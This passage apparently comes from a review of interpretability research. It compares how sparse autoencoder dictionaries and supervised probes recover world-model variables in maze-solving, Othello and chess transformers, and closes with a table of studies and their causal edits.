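Transformers that solve mazes come closer to the expected match. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), Spies, Edwards and colleagues studied two six-layer models, Stan and Terry, with the same width as Othello-GPT. Each model reads a maze as a list of connections between neighbouring cells, with a semicolon after each connection, followed by the start and the target, and then writes out the path. Stan solves 96.6% of mazes and Terry solves 94.3%. They differ mainly in how they encode a token's position in the text.

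The researchers trained autoencoders on the residual stream after the first layer, then used decision trees to find which latents at a semicolon indicated the connection just before it. Each connection had one latent in the model Terry and two in the model Stan, where a general latent for semicolons accompanied one specific to the connection. A second autoencoder trained on Stan gave the same result.

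Spies and colleagues checked these latents against the mechanism that produces them. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight attention heads and all four of Terry's copy information about the two connected cells to the semicolon. For Stan, the vectors these heads write closely match the dictionary directions, once the comparison allows for the general semicolon latent. Replacing a head's output with its average over mazes without the connection also changed the expected latents. The dictionary and the attention analysis thus identify the same units independently, a check that the Othello studies lack.

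To test causality, the researchers switched a connection's latent on by setting it to its highest observed value, or off by setting it to zero. The models then behaved as if the maze had gained or lost that connection. Switching latents on worked better than switching them off, perhaps because a switched-off connection is still in the text, where later layers can access it. The models could also handle mazes with more connections than those in training if the researchers added the extra ones through latents, but they failed when the text listed all the connections.

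Earlier attempts to change the behaviour of maze models by editing along probe directions had failed. Spies and colleagues suggest that in a model like Stan, a probe direction for one connection would also disturb the general semicolon latent. The dictionary therefore worked better than supervised probes for editing the maze model, whereas in Othello edits along probe directions work very well.

The sparsity argument may explain why mazes gave such a clean result. Each semicolon follows only one connection, so two connections never have to share the same activation vector, and a conjunction latent would not reduce the number of active latents. An Othello activation, by contrast, represents dozens of discs at once. The maze task is also easier because each connection is written directly in the text, whereas Othello-GPT has to compute which discs have flipped. The study therefore shows that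 a dictionary can isolate variables that a model uses, but under conditions that favour one latent per fact.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the main studies. "Match to probes" gives a score only where a study allows some comparison with supervised probes.

| Study and model | Target | Match to probes | Encodings the probes had not targeted | Causal test of latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
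| Huben, weaker Othello-GPT | 180 square states | Accurate latents for 33 | None confirmed; one latent, judged by eye, may mark a line of white discs | None |
| Karvonen and colleagues, Othello-GPT | Discs on squares | Board F1 of 0.95; probes 0.99 | None described | None |
| Karvonen and colleagues, ChessGPT | Pieces on squares and chess concepts | Board F1 of 0.85; probes 0.98 | Piece configurations; rook attacks on a queen | None; Kutasov and Steinberg later activated check latents, which made king moves more likely |
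| Cao and colleagues, Othello-GPT | Discs and illegal moves | Board F1 from 0.46 to 0.94 across eight designs | Changes between positions that help to detect illegal moves | None |
| Du and colleagues, own Othello model | Tile colour and stability | No like-for-like comparison | Stability, or simpler facts such as occupied corners | None |
| He and colleagues, small Othello model | How moves update the board | Same types of feature as earlier probes, without counts | Groups of squares that change together | Patching within single MLPs |
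| Zhang, 6×6 Othello model | Rules for individual latents | No direct comparison | Last move; stage of the game | Six edits in one game; board edits only partly successful |
| *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, BT4 | Threats and candidate moves | No comparison | A bishop's control of a distant square; later moves | Edits to three latents cut a mating move from 28.8% to 0.7% |
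| Jiao and colleagues, Maia-2 | 172 chess concepts | No comparable score for latents | None sought | At the lowest ratings, best moves rose from 14.4% to 42.7% |
| Spies and colleagues, two maze models | Connections between cells | One or two latents per connection; no probe score | A general semicolon latent | Edits changed the path; adding connections worked better than removing them |
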